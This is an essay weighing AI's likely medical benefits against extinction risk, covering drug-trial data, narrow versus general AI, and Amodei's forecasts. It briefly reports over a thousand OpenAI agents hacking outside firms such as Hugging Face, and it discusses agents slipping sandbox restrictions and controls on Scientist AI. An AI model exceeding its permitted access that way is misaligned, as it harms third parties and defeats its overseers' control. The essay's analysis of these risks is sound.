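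The trial took place in China and included 71 patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes four equal groups, which received 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients could continue their usual medicines. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

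The result is promising because the disease normally makes breathing steadily worse. But each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients would live longer.

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a treatment for the skin disease psoriasis, which the FDA should decide on in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Its approval would be a milestone for the industry but would have little effect on death rates.

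Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, but the drug didn't get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Failures are normal in drug development, so it is more useful to compare the success rates of AI-derived drugs and other drugs.

Phase 1 trials test safety in a small group of people, phase 2 trials look for signs that a drug works, and phase 3 trials test it in hundreds or thousands of patients. According to ProMarket, Boston Consulting Group analysed about two dozen AI-discovered molecules and found that 80% to 90% succeeded in phase 1, compared with a historical rate of about half. Only about 40% succeeded in phase 2, which is normal for the industry. A later comparison, in PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals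 Hit $46 Billion*, gives a phase 2 rate of 45% for companies built around AI and 29% for the whole industry, but the article describes the data as limited.

The apparent advantage depends heavily on the comparison. A phase 2 success rate of 45% is far above 29% but only slightly above 40%. The usual phase 1 rate is about 70%, not half, according to the FDA figures on AIAIAI.FYI. This table uses the FDA figures as the baseline and shows how much a drug's overall chances would improve with better results in the first two phases.

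| Scenario | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rates | 70% | 33% | 27.5% | 6.4% |
| AI improves phase 1 only | 85% | 33% | 27.5% | 7.7% |
| AI improves phases 1 and 2 | 85% | 45% | 27.5% | 10.5% |

On the more optimistic figures, about one drug in ten would pass all three phases instead of one in sixteen. That would be valuable, but most drugs would still fail. The phase 3 success rate for AI-derived drugs is assumed, because too few have reached that stage to measure it.

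If AI helps chemists design safer molecules, AI-designed drugs should do better in phase 1. Phase 2 is harder because even a well-designed drug fails if its target plays little part in the disease. There will soon be more evidence, since 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials by 2026 and 60 had completed phase 1, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

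### How much time AI saves

The largest reported time savings come before human trials begin. Insilico took 18 months to get from a target to the drug candidate rentosertib, a process that Singh says normally takes three to four years. The company says it found the compound for a newer cancer drug in about six months, compared with more than four years by traditional methods (Khaleej Times, *UAE develops first AI-discovered drug candidate in less than 12 months*, 2026). That drug has been tested only in laboratories and animals.

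Suppose AI cut discovery time to zero and changed nothing else. The table shows the effect on one typical successful drug.

| Stage | Usual time (years) | With instant discovery (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a drug | 4 | 0 |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 1 trial | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 2 trial | 2 | 2 |
| Phase 3 trial | 3 | 3 |
| Regulatory review | 1 | 1 |
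| Total | 12 | 8 |

AI would save four of the 12 years, or a third. The phase 2 and 3 times fall within the FDA's ranges, which are several months to two years for phase 2 and one to four years for phase 3. Phase 1 usually takes several months, so its time in the table includes some setup. The times for safety tests and regulatory review are assumptions. If development took 15 years, Bilodeau's upper figure, the same four years would be 27% of the total.

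AI could also shorten later stages. Software that searches medical records for suitable patients might speed up recruitment, and regulators could use AI to check applications. If recruitment took six months less in both phase 2 and phase 3, and the review took half as long, the total would fall from eight years to six and a half.

The wait for results is harder to shorten, as the earlier example of a drug that slows ageing showed. In December 2025, the FDA accepted its first AI tool for use in drug trials, a tool that helps specialists score liver samples. It can make scoring easier, but the drug being tested still needs time to change the liver.

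Avoiding failures could save as much time as faster discovery. Suppose the first drug for a disease fails in phase 2, after eight years, and researchers then start again. The successful drug arrives 20 years after the work began. Instant discovery would cut this to 12 years. Choosing the right drug the first time would also cut it to 12 years, even if discovery remained as slow as it is now. In practice, several companies often work on a disease at once, so each failure causes less delay.

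The remaining eight years matter most to old people. In Jones's model, when utility is near its ceiling, delaying the halving of mortality by eight years lowers the acceptable extinction risk only from 25% to 22%. But at 2024 American death rates, only slightly more than half of 80-year-olds would survive an eight-year wait for a drug.

### Trial results and much stronger AI

AI often changes before researchers finish testing it. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, and the trial's final results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined. In the comparison of software versions, version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. Some of these may not have been visible on the earlier scan, in which case better software could not have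 found them.

Language models are improving quickly too, but few trials have tested them on medical work. The only one in Taj and colleagues' review involved 50 doctors, who scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a model's help and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A more recent trial in Ong and colleagues' review covered 107 patients who might have an inherited heart-muscle disease. In 46.7% of cases, specialists preferred the assessments cardiologists made with AI help, and in 32.7% they preferred those made without it. Neither trial measured whether patients became healthier.

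Trials of today's AI can't show what a system able to invent new kinds of treatment would do, but drug trials could give an early sign. If stronger AI gives researchers a much better understanding of disease, more of their drugs should succeed in phase 2, and this would become clear years before death rates fell. Testing Jones's assumption directly would require the advanced AI itself, the treatments it produced and years of follow-up, so the results would come too late to help society decide whether to take the risk.

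## Whether narrow scientific AI could deliver the medical gains

Better medicine may not require the most dangerous AI systems. Several researchers propose building AI for biology and other sciences while holding back general AI. They hope to keep most of the medical benefit and avoid most of the extinction risk.

### Tool AI, hard limits and Scientist AI

Max Tegmark is an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He calls his version of the proposal "tool AI". Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) quotes him describing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

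According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, Tegmark lists three "superpowers" an AI system can have: skill in a particular domain, generality (the ability to do many kinds of task) and autonomy. He thinks people can control a system with one or two of them, but a system with all three could replace people entirely. A self-driving car has skill and autonomy but lacks generality, because it can only drive.

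In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023), who helped found the same institute, argues for hard global limits on AI that would close "the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he promises "all of the benefits without the risks" if AI remains a human tool. He is more modest in the conclusion, where he proposes keeping AI's general ability at about the human level and accepts that the permitted systems would still pose many risks. He would also let humanity go further later, given strong safety guarantees and a global discussion, so his plan would delay the gains from general AI but might not give them up.

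In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a general AI without autonomy instead of a narrow one. Their "Scientist AI" would know about many fields, form theories and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals and take no actions. A researcher could ask it how likely a drug is to shrink a tumour, and then decide what to do with the answer.

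Bengio and his colleagues suggest two ways to stop such a system from developing goals. Developers could train it on an objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after it answers, so that influencing people wouldn't help it meet the objective. They could also ask it only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. The system would have less opportunity to choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

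LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is still developing Scientist AI. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, partly to speed up scientific research, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*. Nobody has yet shown that a system without goals can match the best AI agents at research.

The Townhall opinion article *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) would instead let companies keep their general AI but have them use at least 75% of their computing power to serve users, including researchers. It cites an estimate that they now use less than 40% this way. The change would leave less computing power for building stronger models, so the danger could grow more slowly. But existing general systems would keep running, and more people would use them.

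### What AlphaFold and AlphaGenome changed

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known narrow scientific AI. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids, usually within minutes or hours. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as scientists had worked out by experiment.

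These predictions seem to have increased laboratory work instead of replacing it. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies research policy, estimated in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so AlphaFold may not have caused all of the difference. The estimate also measures research output, not health. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which is more directly useful for designing drugs.

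AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, predicts how a change in DNA affects gene activity. Each of the roughly three billion letters in the human genome could change to any of three others, so there are about nine billion possible single-letter mutations, too many for laboratories to test. According to another Townhall article, a free research tool based on AlphaGenome came out in September 2026. The tool could help doctors work out which of a patient's mutations causes a disease, although knowing the cause doesn't always lead to a treatment.

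Neither system has measurably lowered death rates, but it is too early to expect this. AlphaFold 2 became widely available in 2021. If a company had used it that year to begin a typical 12-year drug project, the drug would reach patients in 2033.

A more serious limit is that few problems in biology have as much good data as protein structure prediction. AlphaFold's strength comes from a specialised collection of protein structures that scientists built over decades, as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* points out. No similar collection exists for treatments that slow human ageing, because nobody has yet found such a treatment. Narrow AI may therefore be weakest on ageing, where success would lengthen lives the most.

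Narrow AI has a better record in hospitals so far than general AI. The AI systems linked to fewer deaths in randomised trials, such as the Taiwanese alerts based on heart recordings, do one specialised job, while trials of general language models have mostly tested whether they improve doctors' reasoning. Rentosertib, the lung drug that did well in a small trial, also came from specialised software, made for drug discovery. Some medical gains therefore don't require general AI, but those gains are far smaller than a halving of mortality.

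### What general AI has found in biology

General AI systems have produced several biological findings since 2025. In February 2025, Google reported that Co-Scientist, which uses a general language model, had taken days to propose an explanation of how some bacterial DNA spreads between species. A team at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after years of work but had not yet published it. The system could, however, draw on an important clue in one of the team's earlier papers.

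In May 2025 the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse reported that its system, Robin, had identified an existing glaucoma drug as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Scientists tested the drug on cells in a laboratory, not on patients.

The most disputed claim came in September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a laboratory that the company set up that spring to see whether general models could speed up discoveries in biology. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool.

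Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents, which can plan and carry out tasks by themselves, examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They narrowed them to about 3,500, then to 20. Anthropic says the same analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

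Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that one agent flagged a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an enzyme gene in a virus that infects bacteria. The agent noted the likeness to CRISPR, measured the gaps between the repeats and searched the scientific literature. Scientists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic claimed that the wider system, which includes the repeats and a second protein of unknown function, was new. Anthropic's laboratory tests showed that the virus copies the repeats into separate short pieces of RNA, as bacteria do with CRISPR.

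Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does or whether it can edit genes. Independent scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic published them. Human scientists carried out all the experiments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary". Amodei also said that a Stanford University team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

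Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had already found essentially the same thing. The group had studied the system for four years and shared its unpublished research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN that the material on his private Claude account included drafts of his dissertation.

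Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his group's work, and he says he can't prove that it did. He says information about the research may have reached the model during training, but he finds it more plausible that Anthropic's staff gave the search more knowledge and direction than the company's account suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and that its lead author used to work with one of CRISPR's inventors.

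Because of the dispute, the finding is weak evidence that general AI can make discoveries without expert help. It is better evidence that such a system can quickly search more data than people could read, which even critics accept is useful. Anthropic followed the finding in October with a report on proteins Claude designed to bind scorpion toxins, and OpenAI published a case study on antibiotic discovery in September. None of these results has yet become a treatment.

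### Whether medical research needs general AI

Supporters of general AI argue that predicting a protein's shape is only one step in research. Scientists also have to choose a question, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide what to try next. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) imagines AI that does all of a biologist's work, including directing experiments, instead of only analysing data.

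Amodei uses the history of CRISPR to support the argument. Researchers first noticed its repeats in the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone turned it into a general tool for editing genes. He thinks more intelligence could have shortened this wait. Missed connections probably caused some of the delay, but scientists also needed experiments to find out what the repeats did, and the first CRISPR treatment reached the market only in 2023. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the effort goes into turning a pattern into something useful, rather than spotting it.

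An AI that plans research could reduce the number of experiments as well as the time spent planning. Suppose a project needs two months of planning and eight months of laboratory work. An AI that planned instantly but no better than a person would cut the total from ten months to eight. If its plans were also good enough to halve the number of experiments, the project would take four months. General AI could therefore shorten projects a great deal even if each experiment remains slow, but only if its judgement is much better than that of the scientists it replaces.

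The evidence for such judgement is thin. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but that the full cycle, in which AI proposes an idea, learns from an experiment and improves the idea, is "still often anecdotal". AI has less feedback to learn from in biology than in mathematics. A computer can check a proposed mathematical answer almost immediately and at little cost, while each biological test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

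A commenter on *The costs of caution*, Piper's essay on delaying AI, suggests that general AI could avoid slow human trials by developing another reliable way to show that a drug works. Regulators might then change their rules, or patients might buy the drug in countries that already allow it. But researchers would first have to check the new method against the results of many human trials. A specialised model of the human body might also be able to replace human trials.

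Some critics doubt that a lack of intelligence is the main obstacle to medical progress. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who also works at the Future of Life Institute, argues that poor data, the complexity of biology and badly designed incentives do more to hold back cancer cures. If she is right, general AI would add little to what narrow tools could achieve, but the same obstacles would also limit narrow tools, so the expected benefit of both would be lower.

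Human scientists could plan the research while narrow models make the predictions, as already happens with AlphaFold. This approach would probably continue to produce useful medicines. It seems less likely to compress a century of progress into a few years, because the number of skilled scientists would still limit the number of projects. The choice between narrow and general AI therefore matters most to someone who expects the largest and fastest medical gains.

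### Whether the tools would stay narrow

The boundary between scientific tools and general AI is already blurred. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, Microsoft's Quine, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Anthropic's Claude Science all work like general language models but also draw on specialised scientific data. A ban on general AI could make these products worse or remove them. The Townhall article on AlphaGenome mixes the two categories when it argues that regulators should treat medical tools differently from general language models, but then cites OpenAI's antibiotic work with general-purpose AI as a reason not to slow medical AI.

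AlphaFold shows that a narrow model can be a powerful scientific tool. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about 11 days on 128 processor cores, far less computing power than the strongest language models need. Limits on very large training runs could therefore stop the most powerful general models without affecting tools like AlphaFold, although they would affect scientific models that need as much computing power as general ones. Because the same chips can train either kind of model, inspectors would have to check how companies used their hardware as well as how much they owned.

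Money could be a bigger problem than hardware for narrow scientific AI. General AI has many kinds of paying customers, whereas AlphaFold's database is free and its users are mostly scientists. Governments might have to pay for narrow tools if companies could no longer fund them with profits from general models.

Tools that only answer questions can also be turned into agents. A programmer can write software that repeatedly queries a model for the next step towards a goal, carries out that step and feeds back the result. Bengio's safeguards could stop Scientist AI from developing its own goals, but they wouldn't stop a user from connecting it to software like this. Preventing that would require control over who can use the model and what programs they can connect to it.

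Users have a strong reason to make the connection because it saves them time. Anthropic's 950 agents finished their search in 21 hours because nobody had to approve each step. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face. In both cases, large numbers of agents acted without close supervision. The ability to work this way makes agents useful in research but also harder to control.

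A laboratory could reduce the danger by giving agents a copy of a DNA database and no internet connection. The agents could still do much of the searching, though they might miss recent papers. This would be less safe than using a system that couldn't pursue goals, since an agent might find a way around the restrictions.

Bengio's plan may also lead back to more powerful AI, because one of the three uses he and his colleagues propose for Scientist AI is helping researchers build superintelligent systems more safely. Society could then get the larger medical gains later and at lower risk, but if the safety research failed, Scientist AI might have sped up the development of the technology it was meant to replace.

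### Biological models and weapons

People could still misuse a scientific AI that has no goals of its own. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, reported that they had taken a narrow model they normally used to avoid toxic molecules and changed its settings to favour toxicity. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that they predicted would be toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them, and making and spreading a poison would be much harder than designing one on a computer.

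A chemical weapon would be very unlikely to kill everyone, but an engineered disease could spread by itself. Models that predict or design biological sequences may therefore be more dangerous. The physicist Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that people focus too much on whether AI will escape human control. He thinks how much power it gives its users matters more, since an obedient system could help a doomsday cult.

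Nielsen recalls that scientists accidentally made mousepox, a virus that infects mice, far more lethal, and that later researchers made a version that killed even vaccinated mice. Neither group used advanced AI. Ordinary research can therefore produce dangerous knowledge, and faster research of any kind could produce more of it.

Developers can exclude data on dangerous viruses from a model's training, and companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers request. These measures would make misuse harder, but they would hinder some vaccine research, and a determined group might train its own model. Narrow biological AI could also help defenders by speeding up the design of vaccines and tests.

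The weapons problem is a stronger reason to regulate biological models than to prefer general AI. A general system could use the same models and also help an inexperienced person with planning and laboratory work. Holding back general AI would leave some of the danger in place but would not necessarily add to it.

### How narrow AI lowers the risk cutoff

Jones's model gives general AI credit for the whole fall in mortality. If narrow AI could achieve part of that fall, society should judge general AI only by what it would add. Suppose narrow AI cut yearly mortality from 1% to 0.75%, and general AI could cut it further to 0.5%. Near the ceiling on well-being, with Jones's discount rate, the cutoff for general AI becomes

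δ\* = (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.75) = 14.3%

Without narrow AI, the highest extinction risk worth accepting to build general AI would be 25%. A society facing a 20% risk should therefore build general AI if it has no other way to lower mortality, but not if narrow AI can safely deliver half the gain.

The table shows how the cutoff changes with narrow AI's share of the gain. The last column uses Jones's full formula with γ = 2 and assumes that general AI raises growth from 2% to 10%.

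| Share of the mortality cut from narrow AI | Mortality with narrow AI only | Cutoff for general AI, mortality only | Cutoff with faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 25% | 29% |
| A quarter | 0.875% | 20% | 24% |
| Half | 0.75% | 14% | 19% |
| Three-quarters | 0.625% | 8% | 12% |
| All | 0.5% | 0% | 4% |

The half share is an assumption that neither AlphaFold's record nor the clinical trials can confirm. Real death rates give a lower cutoff for the same share. Cutting mortality by a quarter at every age would add about three years to a 40-year-old American's life, and halving it would add seven. If narrow AI delivered the first three years, general AI would add only the other four, and its undiscounted cutoff would fall from 15% to about 8%.

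The cutoff falls less if general AI builds on the gains from narrow AI. If narrow AI cuts mortality to 0.75% and general AI then halves that to 0.375%, the mortality-only cutoff is 21%, not much below the original 25%. Narrow AI weakens the case for general AI most when both would defeat the same diseases, and least when general AI would do something narrow AI couldn't, such as slow ageing.

If narrow AI could also halve mortality, but 20 years later than general AI, the cutoff for general AI would be about 8%, far below 25%. Speed would still matter, because many people who are old today would die during those 20 years.

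Narrow AI may also carry some extinction risk, such as from engineered diseases. If this risk were 2% and general AI didn't share it, the 14% cutoff would rise to 16%. If general AI carried the same risk in addition to its other risks, the comparison would hardly change.

These calculations assume that society can build narrow AI and hold back general AI. Suppose it can build general AI with a 20% extinction risk, which is above the 14% cutoff. If it holds back, there is a 50% chance that a less careful rival will build general AI with a 30% risk. Building first is worth 53 discounted years of life per person. Holding back is worth 57 if the rival also holds back and 47 if it doesn't, an average of 52, so building first is slightly better, provided that it stops the rival. If an agreement lowered the chance that the rival would build to 25%, holding back would be worth almost 55 years, making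 it the better choice.

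## Forecasts of AI-driven cures and the case against them

How much general AI would add to medicine depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The most detailed forecast is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicts that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

### How a century of biology could fit into ten years

Amodei's timeline begins when "powerful AI" arrives, his term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would have no body but could direct laboratory robots and human staff. In 2024 he thought it might arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

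Amodei accepts that even this system would face limits. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Good data are scarce, partly because the body is so complex that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one part. Rules on clinical trials add delay. He expects AI to get around some of these limits in time, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

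His case for speed depends on a small number of major discoveries, often tools such as gene editing or genome sequencing. He estimates that biologists make about one a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. A few scientists tend to make several each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier, as he argues about CRISPR, and many began as small projects with little support. Most don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

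These are good reasons to think that better scientists would discover more. They are weaker evidence for a factor of ten, because Amodei's list contains only ideas that worked. Scientists also had promising ideas that failed in the laboratory, and the list can't show whether more intelligent scientists would have been able to tell these from the ones that worked in advance.

The factor of ten also applies only to discoveries, not to medicine as a whole. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress, and AI speeds up only that half. Progress would then be 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years' worth. The gain is much smaller if each discovery has to wait for tests of the last one. If discovery and testing take equally long today and testing doesn't speed up, each round would take 55% as long as it does now, and ten years would bring only 18 years' worth. Amodei expects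 more because he thinks most discoveries can proceed in parallel and the rest of medicine mostly follows from them.

### The diseases he expects AI to defeat

Amodei predicts that within five to ten years of powerful AI, medicine will reliably prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, and cure most genetic and mental illnesses. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more. He also expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years, which might give most people now alive enough time to benefit from later advances. He says he used no rigorous method and that his predictions will almost certainly be wrong in their details.

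His cancer prediction goes further than the trend he cites for it. He says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 64% to 87% over another 50 to 100 years, and a 95% drop would take almost 150 years.

The lifespan prediction departs much further from past trends. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. But much of that gain came from saving children, and even at the record pace of three months a year, another century would raise American life expectancy only to about 104. Amodei acknowledges that the next doubling would require treatments that slow ageing, and points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. No treatment has yet lengthened maximum lifespan in people, so his prediction depends on a new kind of medicine as well as faster research.

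Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on *60 Minutes* that AI can be used to "cure all disease", according to the magazine The Argument. Amodei, by contrast, expects some rare cancers to persist. Olshansky estimates that curing every fatal disease would raise life expectancy only to about 90 unless medicine also slowed ageing.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that AI with 10 gigawatts of computing power might work out how to cure cancer. Transformer, a publication about AI, responds that the world's AI data centres already have an estimated 30 gigawatts. This rebuttal is weak because most of that power goes to other work, but Altman gives no reason for his figure.

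### What Amodei has said since 2024

In 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away. His earliest date for it has therefore moved from 2026 to about 2027.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from 2026, is about what happens after a discovery. He expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, with larger benefits and fewer side effects, including some for diseases that nobody has treated successfully. But he says that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and that AI will overload the process unless governments reform it.

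This is hard to reconcile with his original timetable, which assumed a delay of about one year per drug. If the delay were seven and a half years, only treatments that AI found in its first two and a half years would reach patients within ten years. His medical forecast therefore depends on governments as well as AI.

Amodei wants regulators to set standards now for accepting computer predictions of a drug's toxicity and best dose. He also suggests "synthetic control arms", in which data replaces some of the patients who would otherwise receive a placebo or the usual treatment. He proposes stricter regulation for AI itself, including compulsory testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones.

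In a 2026 post that Transformer quotes, Amodei called the promise to cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and said that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. He argued that the way to win people over was to cure cancer, and he did not withdraw the prediction.

### A patient who would rather wait

In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, hopes that superhuman AI will arrive late, even though she has more to gain from a fast cure than most people. She is 35 and carries a mutation that gives women a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Her mother had breast cancer at 45, and Pierson recently had her ovaries removed as a precaution. Amodei mentored her when she was a student.

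Pierson doubts that AI will cure cancer soon. AI improves fastest where it can practise without limit and see exactly what happens, as it can in chess and, to a large extent, in mathematics and coding. Cancer researchers have finite data from slow experiments and trials, and they can't ethically experiment on patients as freely as a program tries chess moves. Even good data show only part of how a cancer develops.

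She also thinks scientists have not yet taken full advantage of the AI they already have. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data. Now they describe their ideas in plain English, and one recently made a medical discovery with AI's help.

Her other reason is that society isn't ready for the wider effects of stronger models. Her example is Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic feared that people might use the model to develop biological weapons, so it initially blocked answers to most basic biology questions, which made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models. The company called the block temporary. Within days the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic shut it down, although 9to5Mac reports that the company released an updated version in September.

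If Pierson is right that a cure isn't close, she loses little by waiting. But in a passage that Transformer quotes, she says she would wait "a little longer" even if it meant losing her fertility and living with the risk. Her essay is good evidence that a person with a strong interest in speed can still prefer caution. Its value as evidence about how fast AI could find a cure depends entirely on its argument about data and trials.

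### Whether medicine lacks intelligence or data

The physician Emilia Javorsky argues that data and incentives hold back cancer cures. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she said she lost her father to cancer more than a decade ago. The *AI vs Cancer summary* of her essay lists IBM's Watson, Google's longevity company Calico and 13 years of AI drug start-ups as efforts that promised to transform medicine and achieved much less. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with a lot of the essay and calls Amodei's claim about doubling lifespans "deluded".

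Another claim in the summary is that cancer mortality has stayed largely flat, which seems to contradict Amodei's figure of a 2% fall each year. They could both be right if the summary counts all cancer deaths in an ageing population and Amodei's figure measures the risk at each age. The risk at each age is the better guide to medical progress, so this part of the case against Amodei is weak.

The rising cost of drug development is stronger evidence that computing power alone doesn't produce cures. According to *Must AI cure cancer?* from Faster, Please!, the cost of developing a new medicine has roughly doubled every nine years, even as computing has become cheaper and faster.

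Amodei replies that powerful AI would do more than compute, because it could run the research itself and invent new ways to measure things. A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, another sceptical essay, similarly objects that the limits of language models from July 2025 don't refute a claim about very different future systems. The objection is fair, but it also means that AI's record so far can do little to support Amodei's claim.

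The objection about data applies to future systems too. Transformer explains that, besides its protein data, AlphaFold had a single kind of answer to produce and a reliable way to check it. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and researchers have no comparable data on it. Researchers have to kill a cell to measure what is inside it, so they can't follow the same cell as it changes. Old laboratory records are so disorganised that the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe doubts that anyone can make them usable.

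Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with the many small decisions in laboratory biology and that no laboratory could measure primate lifespans on a large scale. Martin Borch Jensen of Gordian Biotechnology also expects AI to get stuck where researchers can't produce enough data. Both men run biotechnology companies, which investors may value more highly if they believe biological data are scarce. But Kimmel would also benefit from optimism about AI and ageing, so his caution is somewhat more credible.

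Regina Barzilay, who develops AI for drug research at MIT, says in the Koch Institute's *AI at MIT* that scientists can't cure Alzheimer's or very advanced cancer because they don't fully understand these diseases at the molecular level. This explanation could support either side. Amodei agrees with it about Alzheimer's, but he thinks better measuring tools could solve this kind of problem, and he expects AI to invent them. The disagreement is then about how long it would take to build the tools and to collect data from patients as their diseases progress.

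### Whether better drugs would mean faster trials

Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. An example supports him. Suppose half of the patients with a certain cancer die within five years. In a group of 200 on the usual treatment, about 26 would die in the first year. If a new drug prevented 95% of these deaths, only one or two patients would die, and the benefit would be obvious. If it prevented 10%, about 23 would die, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

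A drug's benefit, however large, can't shorten every trial. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, points out in Transformer that making a drug more likely to work doesn't make it faster to prove that it works. To learn whether patients stay free of cancer for five years, researchers have to wait five years. Amodei's best example is the Covid-19 vaccines, which regulators approved within nine months, but people show signs of Covid-19 within days of catching it. Alzheimer's develops over many years, so a trial of a drug to prevent it would take much longer.

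The pharmacologist David Siderovski says drug development takes ten years because it is deliberately slow, to make sure drugs are safe and effective (Fortune, 2025). Teslo wants more and faster early trials in people, whereas Amodei wants regulators to demand less from trials. Both would like trials to measure biomarkers, which are early signs in the body that predict the outcome, instead of waiting a long time for deaths or relapses.

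Amodei thinks the most important missing tool for research on ageing may be a reliable biomarker. AI could help find one by searching large sets of medical records, but confirming it would still require human studies, which would run at today's pace. The first drugs against ageing would therefore take the longest to arrive, even if later ones came quickly.

### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It compares the forecasts of AI experts with those of the public and of superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate predictions in the past.

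The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave between 18 August and 15 September 2025. One question asked what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs or products derived from them. The median expert answered 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040. For 2040, the public answered 15% and the superforecasters 45%.

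A quarter of the experts expected 10% or less in 2040, and another quarter expected 50% or more. Part of the gap comes from the question, since many of those with high forecasts assumed that AI would be a standard tool by then and counted any drug it had helped to find. Others thought that one best-selling drug could dominate sales. The 2040 figures may therefore be a better guide to how widely companies will use AI than to how many lives it will save.

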